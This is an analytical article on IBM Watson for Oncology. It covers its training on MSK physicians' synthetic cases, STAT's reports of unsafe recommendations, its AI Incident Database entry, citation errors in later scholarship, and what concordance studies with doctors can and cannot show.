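# IBM Watson for Oncology as a cautionary case in AI incident databases and scholarship

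## What Watson for Oncology did and what was reported about it

Watson for Oncology was IBM software that ranked treatments for individual cancer patients. It was a form of clinical decision support, which advises clinicians but leaves them responsible for the decision. IBM named it after Watson, the question-answering computer that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In 2012 IBM made an agreement with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK), a New York cancer hospital whose specialists were to teach the software what to recommend. IBM was selling the software by about 2014, and more of its buyers were in India and Southeast Asia than in the United States. Two investigations by STAT, an American health news outlet, damaged the product's reputation in September 2017 and July 2018. It has since become a common example of AI failure and has an entry in the AI Incident Database,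 a public collection of reported harms and near harms involving AI systems.

Much of what outsiders know about how the product worked comes from the first investigation, *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* (Ross and Swetlitz, 2017). It drew on interviews with dozens of doctors, IBM executives and AI experts, and on a training session that STAT attended in New York. A footer on Scientific American's reprint misdates the original to September 2016. The magazine lists the reprint as published on 6 September 2017, and the article discusses events from earlier that year.

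### From patient data to a ranked list

Hospitals either linked the software to their electronic records, which was expensive, or had someone type in each patient's details. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, one of two American hospitals that had adopted the product by 2017, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in the details and then clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, a study of 250 cases, lists the inputs as general information, performance status (how well a patient manages daily life), symptoms, cancer stage and any spread, laboratory and imaging results, pathology, and earlier treatment.

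Watson for Oncology returned treatment options within a minute, sorted into three lists: green for "recommended", amber for "for consideration" and red for "not recommended". According to *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, an evaluation at Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing, green treatments had a strong base of evidence, amber ones were alternatives that an oncologist might judge suitable, and red ones had specific contraindications or strong evidence against them. The software also listed doses and side effects for drugs. It gave no advice on cases outside its scope. In lung cancer, these included patients with isolated metastatic tumours, as *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* notes.

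The key to the colours refers to evidence, but in practice MSK's doctors decided which colour a treatment received, often with little evidence to go on. Ross and Swetlitz describe three of them, specialists in surgery, radiation and drug treatment, meeting with five IBM engineers to prepare the software for bladder cancer. One question was what to recommend when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon, Tim Donahue, noted that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients. The alternative was more chemotherapy, combined with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, remarked that "you don't know if something should be in green without evidence", but the doctors continued working through the scenarios.

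The software also did not learn from patients' outcomes. Its advice followed the preferences of the MSK physicians, regardless of whether patients in the training cases lived or died. Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that where randomised trials are missing, long experience is the next best thing, and that doctors who rarely see a given cancer should be able to draw on it. That is a reasonable argument for a product that passes on one hospital's opinion, but IBM advertised Watson for Oncology as more than that.

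When a user asked for advice, the software's recommendation came from its training. It searched the medical literature only for articles to accompany that recommendation, some of which MSK had selected. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, found that the software recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for some patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Kang would normally keep taxanes for patients whose cancer had. The study the software displayed in support concerned patients with affected lymph nodes, and Kang could not find out why the software had made that choice.

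IBM's publicity blurred this division. A 2016 announcement in Canadian Healthcare Technology about the product's arrival in 21 Chinese hospitals said it found treatment options "by analyzing massive volumes of medical literature". The paper *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role* also repeats a figure of nearly 15 million ingested pages, though it cautions that the recommendations came from MSK's training. Deborah DiSanzo, general manager of IBM Watson Health, told STAT in 2017 that "the bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have". IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. Some customers had accepted the broader claim. The medical director of thoracic oncology at Jupiter described the software's advice to patients as "a worldwide consultation".

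The software's advice reflected American practice and did not always fit conditions abroad. South Korean researchers reported that their country's national insurance did not cover the treatment the software most often recommended for breast cancer. The Taipei Cancer Center otherwise found the advice useful because Taiwan follows American guidelines, but its patients often received lower doses than American patients did. IBM answered that hospitals could customise the software for local practice, drug supply and cost.

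### The internal slides

The 2017 report relied mostly on people outside IBM. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) added criticism from within the company. It drew on two slide presentations from June and July 2017 by Andrew Norden, an oncologist who was then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health and left that August. STAT saw portions of both presentations and reported that they had circulated widely among the division's management. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* (2018) summarised the STAT article on 25 July.

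Norden laid much of the blame on how the software was trained. One or two doctors had trained it for each type of cancer, using synthetic cases, which were hypothetical patients devised by MSK's doctors, rather than the records of patients the hospital had treated. By July 2017, the number of cases for each of eight cancers ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Norden complained that these numbers had been "determined without statistical input".

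The two investigations do not fully agree on whether the training cases were real. Ross and Swetlitz wrote that later sessions on bladder cancer would use real MSK cases to reinforce the training, but Norden's slides, from about the same time, describe the training cases as synthetic. MSK told STAT that the training first used historical cases, in 2014, and that IBM then judged synthetic cases better suited to the purpose. Practice may have differed between cancers, but neither report resolves the discrepancy.

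Norden reported that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" from the software trained this way. MSK's advice sometimes departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), which American oncologists often consult, and in some instances reflected an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". A doctor at Jupiter had told IBM executives that the product was "a piece of s—", that the hospital had bought it partly for marketing, and that it was no use for most cases. Norden also criticized the design of the studies IBM used to promote the product. The slides describe the recommendations as "often inaccurate", but STAT's article doesn't give the number of errors or the number of cases checked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from it.

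STAT's article describes one bad recommendation in detail. For a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of serious bleeding, the software recommended combination chemotherapy together with bevacizumab (Avastin). Bevacizumab carried a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, that it can cause "severe or fatal hemorrhage" and that doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously. Under IBM's own colour scheme, such a treatment belonged on the red list. MSK replied that it believed the recommendation was part of IBM's system testing and had not gone to a real patient. The article neither confirms nor contradicts this. If MSK was right, the example shows that the software made a dangerous error, which was caught in testing, but not that anyone received a dangerous treatment as a result.

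The documents do not mention any patient being harmed, which is roughly how STAT reported it. Two days later, Morris (2018) wrote in Fortune, in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, that "no patients were harmed". The slides cannot support this stronger claim, because they were presentations to managers about training and customer complaints, and a hospital would not record an injury there.

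### What IBM said in public, and the replies

IBM's public statements about real patient data are the hardest to reconcile with the slides. In product information on its website dated 15 February 2017, IBM described the software as comparing patients with "thousands of historical cases". In June 2017, the month of Norden's first presentation, DiSanzo told STAT that doctors liked the product so much that "if I took it away now, I'd have a revolt". In the spring of 2018, when the slides were most of a year old, the senior vice president John Kelly told an audience at a company event that Watson had taken in "all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". He also said it was critical that everyone involved know what data had gone into the training. STAT concluded that IBM executives knew of the inaccurate recommendations. The circulation of the slides supports this conclusion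 for the Watson Health division, but the article does not establish that Kelly had read them.

IBM told the press that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation", as Morris quotes it, and responded mainly by citing growth and recent improvements. The company said that 11 software releases in the past year had added national guidelines for several cancers, and that training now covered 13 cancers. It also said that its oncology and genomics products together were in use at 230 hospitals and had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. These points did not address Norden's account of how the 2017 software had learned its recommendations.

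MSK responded to that account more directly. The hospital argued that standards of care change fast, so a system trained on historical records can learn treatments that doctors have already abandoned. It also argued that a synthetic case can include several acceptable options, while a real record shows only what one patient received. The first point has some merit, since Mark Kris, MSK's lead trainer, had told Ross and Swetlitz that guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed worldwide within a single week. Some of the experts STAT consulted accepted that hypothetical patients could train such a system well if they resembled real ones, and Jonathan Chen of Stanford wanted to see some validation that they did. But MSK's argument concerns only the kind of case used, not the small number of cases and doctors involved. It also makes it harder to explain why IBM kept talking about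 historical patients, since according to MSK, IBM itself had chosen to move away from them.

Norden had proposed that IBM either add enough cases to reflect MSK's practice, with statisticians setting the minimum number, or base the recommendations on standard guidelines and label MSK's own approaches as such. STAT could not tell whether IBM did either. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, a later study, describes the software as incorporating NCCN guidelines, which suggests that IBM moved some way towards the second option. Criticism of the 2017 software therefore does not necessarily apply to later versions.

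### The MD Anderson project

The $62 million loss often attributed to Watson for Oncology came from a different project, the Oncology Expert Advisor. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced in October 2013 that it was building this tool with IBM's Watson technology. MD Anderson (2013) said the tool would weigh connections between a patient's profile and the published literature and guidelines, and could suggest experimental protocols as well as standard therapies. This description was closer to the public's idea of Watson for Oncology than Watson for Oncology itself was. IBM told STAT that the two efforts were separate.

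MD Anderson's Watson project never reached patients as a working product. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reported an audit which found that MD Anderson had skirted the University of Texas System's procurement rules while spending $62.1 million. According to CIO, almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes a passage of the audit stating that the system was not in clinical use and that IBM's support had ended on 1 September 2016.

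Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* gives the audit report's full title as "Special Review of Procurement Procedures". The auditors were examining how the hospital bought the system, so their report is poor evidence about the quality of its medical advice. According to MM&M, IBM told Forbes that the tool had agreed with experts 90% of the time. A more mundane explanation for the failure is that MD Anderson changed its electronic records system partway through and the tool did not work with the new one, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. Lynda Chin, who had led the project, told Ross and Swetlitz that teaching a machine to read medical records had proved much harder than anyone expected, and that even 10,000 lung cancer patients would be too few to reveal the patterns the team was looking for.

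### Withdrawal

Watson for Oncology outlasted the Houston project by several years. In 2019 Korea Biomedical Review described it as quickly losing popularity in South Korean hospitals, which had been among its more enthusiastic customers. Accounts disagree on when IBM withdrew it. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*, relaying a 2021 New York Times article, gives the date as 2020. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the system passed to new owners in 2022, when IBM sold its health data business, now called Merative, to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The 2020 date is more likely, because Watson for Oncology is not among the six product lines that Francisco Partners (2022) named when announcing the purchase.

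## How incident databases and AI failure research record the case

IBM had probably stopped selling Watson for Oncology, or was about to, when the AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020. Its editors wrote the Watson entry from old press reports, as they do for most entries. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), McGregor, Paeth and Lam counted more than 300 incidents in the database after two years, with over 2,000 attached reports. Researchers who study AI failures drew on the same press coverage, and several confused Watson for Oncology with the MD Anderson project.

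### Incident 225

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 225* consists of a short description and a set of fields.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | Internal IBM documents showed customers, among them Jupiter Hospital and MSK, criticising unsafe and incorrect recommendations |
| Incident date | 7 April 2017 |
| Alleged developer | IBM Watson Health |
| Alleged deployers | MSK and Jupiter Hospital |
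| Allegedly harmed | Oncologists, cancer patients, patients, people seeking medical advice |
| Reports | Two press articles from 2018 |
| Risk class | Lack of capability or robustness |

The two press articles count as one source because MassDevice's *IBM Watson delivered ‘unsafe and inaccurate’ cancer recommendations* (2018) summarizes STAT's July 2018 article and adds nothing new about Andrew Norden's slides. Its headline also misquotes the slides' phrase "unsafe and incorrect". The AIID entry uses MassDevice's wording in its title and the slides' wording in its description.

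Neither article mentions 7 April 2017, the date the entry gives for the incident. STAT dates the Norden presentations that the entry describes to 26 June and 27 July of that year, more than two months later at the earliest. Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the database's current rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, a handbook for its editors. They tell editors to use the date of the harmful event if they can establish it, and otherwise a later one, such as the date of the first public report of harm. They suggest a brief note where the choice is not obvious, but the public entry has none. The date may be a slip, or it may come from a source that the editors did not attach.

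The entry also wrongly presents MSK, whose judgement the software reproduced, as a dissatisfied customer. In STAT's article, MSK's doctors train the software, and the hospital's spokeswoman, Caitlin Hool, defends it as providing "safe treatment options". The harshest customer criticism comes from a doctor at Jupiter, and Norden aimed much of the slides' criticism at the training MSK's doctors had given the software. Atherton and McGregor define a developer as whoever "built, trained, supplied, or materially produced" the technology, which would make MSK a developer alongside IBM. The mistake may come from a sentence in STAT's article about doctors "at hospitals helping to promote the product" who privately told IBM that it was no use. A reader could take MSK to be one of those hospitals, but the only doctor STAT quotes is from Jupiter.

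A program assigned the risk class, using a taxonomy from MIT that sorts AI risks into seven domains. "Lack of capability or robustness" is a fair label for software that gave inaccurate advice. The program also listed the AI as the main cause, which is harder to defend because Norden blamed decisions that people had made about its training. It classified the risk as arising after deployment, which is half right because customers did complain about the advice they received, but the fault arose in training. No field covers what IBM told customers about its training data, although this was a large part of STAT's story.

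### Harm, near harm or neither

McGregor and colleagues define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". On the database's blog, they called this definition "eventy", meaning that a risk counts as an incident only once it results in an event.

Nobody in the two attached articles alleges that a patient was harmed. STAT found no mention of patient harm in the documents, and MassDevice wrote that "no adverse events related to the recommendations were reported". The database uses the word "alleged" to avoid asserting more than its sources do, but in this entry the word introduces an allegation that neither article contains. Morris had made the opposite error in Fortune.

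The list of harmed parties has also grown without new evidence. An earlier version of the AI Incident Database entry named only oncologists and cancer patients. The current version adds "patients" and "people seeking medical advice", but cites the same two articles. The database's separate page for oncologists lists the case under the heading "Incidents Harmed By", without the word "alleged", so a count of harms based on such pages would include it.

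Financial loss is a better candidate for harm. The Jupiter doctor complained that the hospital had bought a product it could not use for most cases, and Atherton and McGregor count financial loss as a real harm. But the hospital would then be the harmed party, and the entry lists it only as a deployer.

Atherton and McGregor count a chain of events as near harm only if it could readily have hurt someone and something outside the system stopped it. Their example is a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually does not count.

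The only candidate in STAT's article is the recommendation of bevacizumab for a man with severe bleeding. If MSK was right that this came from system testing, nobody was in danger, and the guide by default does not count errors confined to testing as incidents. If the man was a real patient whose oncologist rejected the advice, the classification would depend on whether the oncologist was part of the system. The guide allows an "AI system" to include human operators and workflows, and MSK described the physician's judgement as part of how the tool was supposed to work, which suggests that the oncologist was a built-in safeguard. But the guide treats a bank employee who stops a fraudulent transfer as an outside intervention, and an oncologist who overrules the software does something similar.

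The case fits better in AIID's other category, the "issue", which covers an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has detected. McGregor and colleagues proposed this category in 2022 because the editors had a backlog of reports that did not qualify as incidents, including at least nine about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The editors were holding those nine until someone could point to a Palestinian whom the system had misidentified. Watson for Oncology was listed as an incident without a known victim. Judging by its number, 225, editors created the entry before the second category existed, when the alternative was to leave the case out. The 2026 guide is stricter and sets a presumption against including general criticism of a product where no harm is identified, but it also advises against revising old entries except in planned projects.

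Other definitions would include the case more easily. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what an AI incident is as of July that year, and adopted a working definition that includes any event that could have resulted in harm but did not. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has a separate class of "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harms such as injury to health. Watson for Oncology's unsafe advice to oncologists about cancer drugs is a hazard in that sense, whether or not anyone followed it.

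### Scalable oversight and the Houston project

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested the vocabulary of AI safety by matching three problems from a widely cited 2016 taxonomy by Dario Amodei and colleagues with real failures. Fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla cars illustrate the danger of letting a system learn by exploring, and MD Anderson's Watson-based Oncology Expert Advisor illustrates the problem of scalable oversight.

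Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when frequent evaluation is impractical, either because dangerous cases are rare or because the goal is hard to specify. Cancer treatment is an example, since judging a recommendation takes a specialist's time and the patient's outcome may not be clear for years. Raji and Dobbe argue that developers of medical AI often cannot access the real setting, so they train on substitutes that leave out things that matter in practice.

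Several details of their example are wrong. They cite an internal investigation that found that the tool fell short of medicine's "gold standard", but the document in their reference list is the University of Texas System's review of procurement procedures. They also write that privacy laws kept Watson from accessing patient records, so it had to learn from guidelines and journals. But Lynda Chin's team had struggled to teach Watson to read patient records, and Raji's own 2022 paper with other colleagues mentions work on the records of MD Anderson's leukemia patients.

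Raji and Dobbe's order of events is also impossible. They describe a cancer drug that American regulators approved in 2018 on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. In their account, lung cancer guidelines changed in response, but four cases were not enough to change Watson's predictions, and the programme shut down "as a result". But IBM's support for the Houston project had ended in September 2016, and the article they cite for the shutdown dates from 2017.

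The drug example fits Watson for Oncology better, which was still on sale in 2018. Norden's slides described that product as slow to adapt to new findings and guidelines. But the mechanism was different. Watson for Oncology did not weigh the evidence of patient cases itself, so its advice on a new drug depended on people updating its training.

These mistakes matter more than they would in many papers, because Raji and Dobbe recommend that researchers work out safety problems inductively, from real cases. Their general argument still holds, but Watson for Oncology would have illustrated it better than the Houston project did, because MSK's synthetic cases stood in for a much larger and more varied population of patients. Privacy law does not explain the use of synthetic cases, since MSK said that the training had begun with historical ones. The Houston project also does not support the claim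 that Watson put patients at risk of worse care, because, as Raji and Dobbe note, no physician used the tool on actual patients.

### Watson in a taxonomy of AI failures

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that AI policy debates tend to assume the systems work. Critics go straight to fairness, explainability or misuse, even though many deployed products fail at their basic task.

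"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" uses cases from AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies compiled with the help of journalism professionals, to show how products fail. From more than 800 cases, the researchers kept 283, dated between 2012 and 2021, in which the technology had been presented as AI, machine learning or data-driven and its failure had caused the reported harm. They split up the cases, tagged each with a cause of failure, and met between rounds to merge and regroup the tags. This gave them ten types of failure in four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication.

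They chose well-known cases from the press and academic literature afterwards, to illustrate the types. Watson is one of these cases, and the paper does not state whether it was also among the 283. The large sample therefore supports the categories, but the paper's account of Watson depends on the separate sources it cites.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" first uses Watson as an example of a "practically impossible" task, one a model cannot perform because the data it needs are missing or unusable. The paper argues that American health records are so fragmented, error-ridden and focused on billing that several medical uses of AI are practically impossible. It gives two examples from IBM's work, which it describes as cancer diagnosis, although Watson for Oncology recommended treatment for patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. One is the use of synthetic cases, which the paper connects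 to the unsafe recommendations. The other is MD Anderson's attempt to extract the timing of treatments from leukemia records, where doctors' notes are especially likely to be muddled.

The MD Anderson example supports Raji and colleagues' point, but the synthetic cases are weaker evidence. By MSK's account, IBM preferred synthetic cases because historical records reflect outdated standards of care, not because the records were unreadable. However, in November 2017 MSK made a deal with Cota, a cancer data company, for help analysing its historical patient records, and Hool told STAT that the insights in medical records were "often inaccessible due to unstructured, disjointed data". This is close to the problem Raji and colleagues describe, although MSK evidently thought Cota could help solve it.

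The paper's "implementation failure" category, for systems whose developers chose poor data or tested them inadequately, describes the 2017 software better than "impossible" does. "Impossible" is too strong because one of Norden's proposals was to base the recommendations on standard guidelines, which would not have required any patient records.

Raji and colleagues also list Watson under "misrepresented capabilities", their term for selling a product for a purpose the seller knows it cannot reliably serve. They acknowledge that Watson may have been capable of specific helpful tasks, which seems to conflict with calling its task impossible. The paper does not distinguish between the task IBM advertised, learning from masses of patient data, and the task of passing on the advice of a few specialists. The two judgements are compatible if the first task was impossible and the second was feasible.

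To support the charge, they write that "At Memorial-Sloan Kettering, after $62 million dollars spent", MD Anderson cancelled its IBM contracts with no results to show. The sentence merges the two hospitals, but the money and the cancelled project were MD Anderson's alone.

Better evidence supports the charge despite this error. IBM's public statements about historical patients did not match its internal slides. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine and biomedical data science at Stanford, told STAT that customers believed they were getting the consensus of all MSK's experts when they were getting that of "a small subset", and he called the marketing "not honest". How much particular executives knew remains uncertain, but this matters less under American consumer protection law, one remedy that Raji and colleagues propose, because the law does not require proof of intent to deceive.

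### How the story changed in retelling

A BigDATAwire article (2021) confused the two hospitals before Raji and colleagues' paper did. It referred to the $62 million that "the cancer clinic" had reportedly spent on developing a system with IBM, then quoted Mark Kris of MSK as the person "who led the deployment". Kris was the lead trainer of Watson for Oncology, a different product. There is no evidence that Raji and colleagues took their error from this article. Both hospitals treat cancer and both worked with IBM on a system called Watson, so two writers could easily have made the same mistake independently.

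BigDATAwire credited the quotation to IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. Strickland's (2019) article in that magazine, *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, covered IBM's medical projects more generally. Raji and Dobbe also cite this article for the cancer drug example and for their view that Watson was better suited to genomics. One of Strickland's explanations was that Watson's language processing "struggled to make sense of medical text" in many of the applications IBM attempted. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told Strickland that such systems could not understand ambiguity and missed subtle clues that a human doctor would notice.

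This explanation fits the Houston project, which depended on extracting information from doctors' notes, but it accounts for much less of what went wrong with Watson for Oncology. Hospital staff could type in the patient's details, and the rankings came from MSK, so the software could give bad advice without misreading anything. Writers who treat "Watson" as a single system can easily apply an explanation of one project to the other.

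Papers from 2026 still use the case but differ on why Watson for Oncology failed. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) write that it "ultimately failed due to inaccurate, unsafe, and biased recommendations", and they use it to argue that people should remain sceptical even of useful AI models. As evidence, they cite a 2017 article by Charlie Schmidt in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, which they summarise as reporting that MD Anderson let its contract with IBM expire before anyone had used Watson on actual patients. That article is about the MD Anderson project, not Watson for Oncology, and it appeared the year before STAT published the slides.

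STAT's 2018 article would have supported calling some of the advice "inaccurate" and "unsafe", but not the claim that this advice caused the product to fail, because IBM was still selling Watson for Oncology at the time. Marai and colleagues' case for scepticism does not depend on this example, since they also describe clinicians trusting wrong predictions from a different medical AI system, whose developers knew the predictions were wrong.

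*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety and security in AI agents, instead attributes the failure to limited training data and weak clinical validation. This is closer to Norden's explanation, but the survey's citation is faulty. It credits Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz with a 2017 STAT article titled "IBM Watson for Oncology: questions about safety, evidence, and clinical validation", and links only to STAT's home page. Neither of STAT's two investigations has that title, and the training-case counts, which are the best evidence for the survey's explanation, first appeared in the 2018 article.

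## What agreement with doctors can and cannot prove

IBM's main evidence for Watson for Oncology was concordance, the share of cases in which the software's advice matched the treatment chosen by a group of doctors. Even a very high rate did not mean that the advice was good. In tests at hospitals in Asia, Europe and the United States, concordance ranged from less than a quarter of cases to almost all. Much of that spread depended on where the doctors worked and what the researchers counted as a match.

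### Bengaluru and Copenhagen

The best-known test took place at Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Center in Bengaluru, India. The hospital's tumor board, a group of 12 to 15 specialists who met weekly, had already chosen treatments for 638 breast cancer patients. Watson for Oncology's advice matched those original decisions in 73% of cases. The board then reconsidered the cases where it had disagreed with the software, and agreement rose to 90%, according to results that lead researcher S. P. Somashekhar presented at a conference in December 2016. The figure was 93% in the 2018 journal article. Targeted Oncology's report on the conference gave an agreement rate of only 45% for cancer that had spread to other parts of the body.

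Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, Denmark's leading hospital, tried the software in 2017, with much worse results. *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) describes the trial, based on interviews with people involved. The hospital entered 31 "virtual patients". About 30% of the recommendations matched Danish best practice, about 30% were somewhat similar, and about 30% were completely different. One doctor called the advice in the last group "seriously flawed". Rigshospitalet decided not to adopt the product, partly because of these results, according to *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020).

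The Danish figures are rounded, but a third of 31 cases is about 10, or 32%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 50%. Including ten partial matches would raise the rate to 65%, with an interval of about 47% to 79%. The real uncertainty is larger, because these intervals treat the cases as a random sample and the virtual patients were not one.

### What counted as a match

At Manipal, a case counted as a match if the board's treatment was on the software's green ("recommended") or amber ("for consideration") list. Coiera (2018) points out in *Journal Review*, a detailed critique of the journal article, that the board's choice was on the green list in only 46% of cases in the first comparison. Coiera also asked how long the amber list was, since a list of ten treatments is more likely to include the board's choice than a list of two. The green list could also contain several treatments,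 so even 46% may overstate how often the software and the board chose the same treatment.

Other researchers mostly used the looser rule, which produces much higher agreement. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine studies of 2,463 patients. They report 81.5% agreement when amber treatments counted and 52.7% when only green ones did. Seven of the studies gave a full breakdown, so the two rules can be compared on the same patients.

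| Test | Cases | Green list or full match | Including amber list or partial match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipal, original decisions | 638 | 46% | 73% |
| Manipal, after the second review | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| Copenhagen | 31 | about 32% | about 65% |
| Seven studies in Zhou and colleagues | 1,738 | 55% | 84% |

Comparing 93% in India with about 30% in Denmark is therefore misleading, because the Indian figure is a loose count after a second review and the Danish figure is a strict count without one. Manipal's first-round figures, 46% and 73%, both fall inside the Danish intervals, so the two tests could be consistent, although their categories are not identical. An amber match at Manipal meant the software had listed the board's exact treatment as an alternative, whereas a partial match in Copenhagen meant the doctors found the advice similar to their own but did not completely agree with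 it.

The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues counted 792 matches among 890 breast cancer patients, 638 of whom came from Manipal. Even if the other 252 patients were all matches, Manipal must have supplied at least 540 matches, or 85% of its cases. The meta-analysis must therefore have used the result of the second review, not the original 73%. Using the original figure would lower the pooled rate for the seven studies from 84% to about 77%.

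### The second review at Manipal

The researchers had good reason to go back to the board, because treatments change and the software was giving current advice on cases that the doctors had decided up to three years earlier. But they asked the board to reconsider only the cases in which it had disagreed with the software, so, as Coiera notes, agreement could only rise or stay the same. The board might have changed its mind about some of the roughly 466 cases that had matched. If it had rejected the software's advice in one in ten of those, the final figure would have been about 86% instead of 93%. Coiera concludes that only the first comparison is usable.

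IBM drew a different lesson from the study in *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, a blog post published on the day of the conference presentation. Its author, Norden, who later wrote the critical internal slides, took the rise from 73% to 90% as a sign that Watson had kept up with the science. He wrote that "Watson wasn't wrong" in metastatic cancer, where agreement was 45%, because doctors had often overridden well-reasoned advice to suit an individual patient. That may be true of some cases, but counting agreement in the software's favour while excusing disagreement means that no result could have been unfavourable.

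Coiera had several further objections. The study left out four rare types of breast cancer that the software had not been trained to handle, so its result does not apply to all breast cancer. Two senior oncology fellows read each patient's record and entered the relevant details by hand, and the researchers did not check whether the two would have entered the same case the same way. Doctors therefore did some of the hardest work, finding and interpreting the facts in a record. The study also covered only one hospital, and the article did not say how typical its patients were.

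### Why agreement is not correctness

Tupasela and Di Nucci use four imagined scenarios to explain why even complete agreement in a faultless study would reveal little about the quality of the advice. If the software and the doctors both choose the best treatment, the software only confirms what the doctors already knew. If both choose a poor treatment, the doctors gain false confidence and the developers believe that the product works. If they disagree, the software may have found a better treatment, in which case patients suffer if the doctors ignore it, or the doctors may be right, in which case patients suffer if the doctors follow the software. An agreement rate cannot show whether a shared choice is good, or who is right when the choices differ.

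Tupasela and Di Nucci also object that IBM hid how the software scored clinical studies. The objection partly misdescribes the product, since MSK's specialists decided the rankings, but this does not weaken their main argument. If anything, the software's dependence on MSK makes agreement harder to interpret, because a comparison with Manipal's board largely measured how often oncologists in Bengaluru and New York would treat a patient the same way.

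Agreement with MSK's own doctors would have been a more informative test, because the software was supposed to reproduce their judgement. Targeted Oncology mentions two earlier studies that measured this, one finding 90% agreement and the other 50%, but gives no details of either. A 50% rate would have been poor for software with that purpose.

A Dutch experiment shows how much the software's results depend on the guideline used for comparison. In *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018) wrote 190 synthetic cases of colon cancer to cover the different branches of the Dutch guideline on chemotherapy after surgery. They raised a red flag when the software recommended chemotherapy that the guideline advised against, and an orange flag when it listed such chemotherapy for consideration. Against the Dutch guideline, 36% of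 cases received a red flag and another 51% an orange one. The same advice produced no flags against the American NCCN guideline. Keikes and colleagues did not try to decide which guideline was better for patients.

Changes in insurance coverage could also affect agreement. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 studies of Watson for Oncology. In one of them, agreement on advanced colorectal cancer in South Korea fell from 64% to 20% after the national insurer began to cover biologic drugs. The doctors had started using the newer drugs, while the software still favoured the older regimens.

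Agreement rates in the review ranged from 23.2% for breast cancer in South Korea to 95.8% for ovarian cancer in China. The Chinese rate represents 23 of only 24 patients. Ovarian cancer also had the fewest training cases in Norden's slides, so high agreement does not reliably indicate thorough training.

### Saving time or improving treatment

Agreement is better evidence that the software can match doctors than that it can improve on them. Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish strategic delegation, where a task is handed to a machine because the machine does it better, from economic delegation, where the machine does it about as well for less time or money. A high rate of agreement is relevant if the aim is to save doctors' time, because it suggests that little would change for patients. But to improve treatment, the software has to disagree with the doctors at least sometimes, since it cannot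 correct a mistake that it shares.

IBM advertised that Watson usually gave the same advice as physicians, which would leave experts free to "focus on what they do best". It also said that the software was detecting patterns "that humans may not have seen". The concordance studies could support only the first claim.

The evidence that the software saved time was promising but thin. Somashekhar said that Manipal's doctors took about 20 minutes per case at first and about 12 once they were used to the process, compared with a median of 40 seconds for the software. Forty seconds seems too short to include the time the fellows spent reading the records. Zhou and colleagues cite a Chinese study of 30 colon cancer patients in which the software saved an average of 8.2 minutes per case. They acknowledge that most of the studies they reviewed had no data on time saved.

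Guy's Cancer Centre in London tested the economic argument most directly. British tumor boards are so busy that they discuss about half of their patients for two minutes or less. In *Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system*, Martin, Ruta and colleagues asked whether some early breast cancer patients could skip the tumor board meeting. They compared the software's advice on 213 past cases with the consensus of two oncologists and two surgeons. The software matched the panel's general plan, such as surgery followed by chemotherapy, in 85% of cases, and the specific type of treatment in 70%. When the researchers counted four known differences between American and British practice as matches, these figures rose to 92% and 89%.

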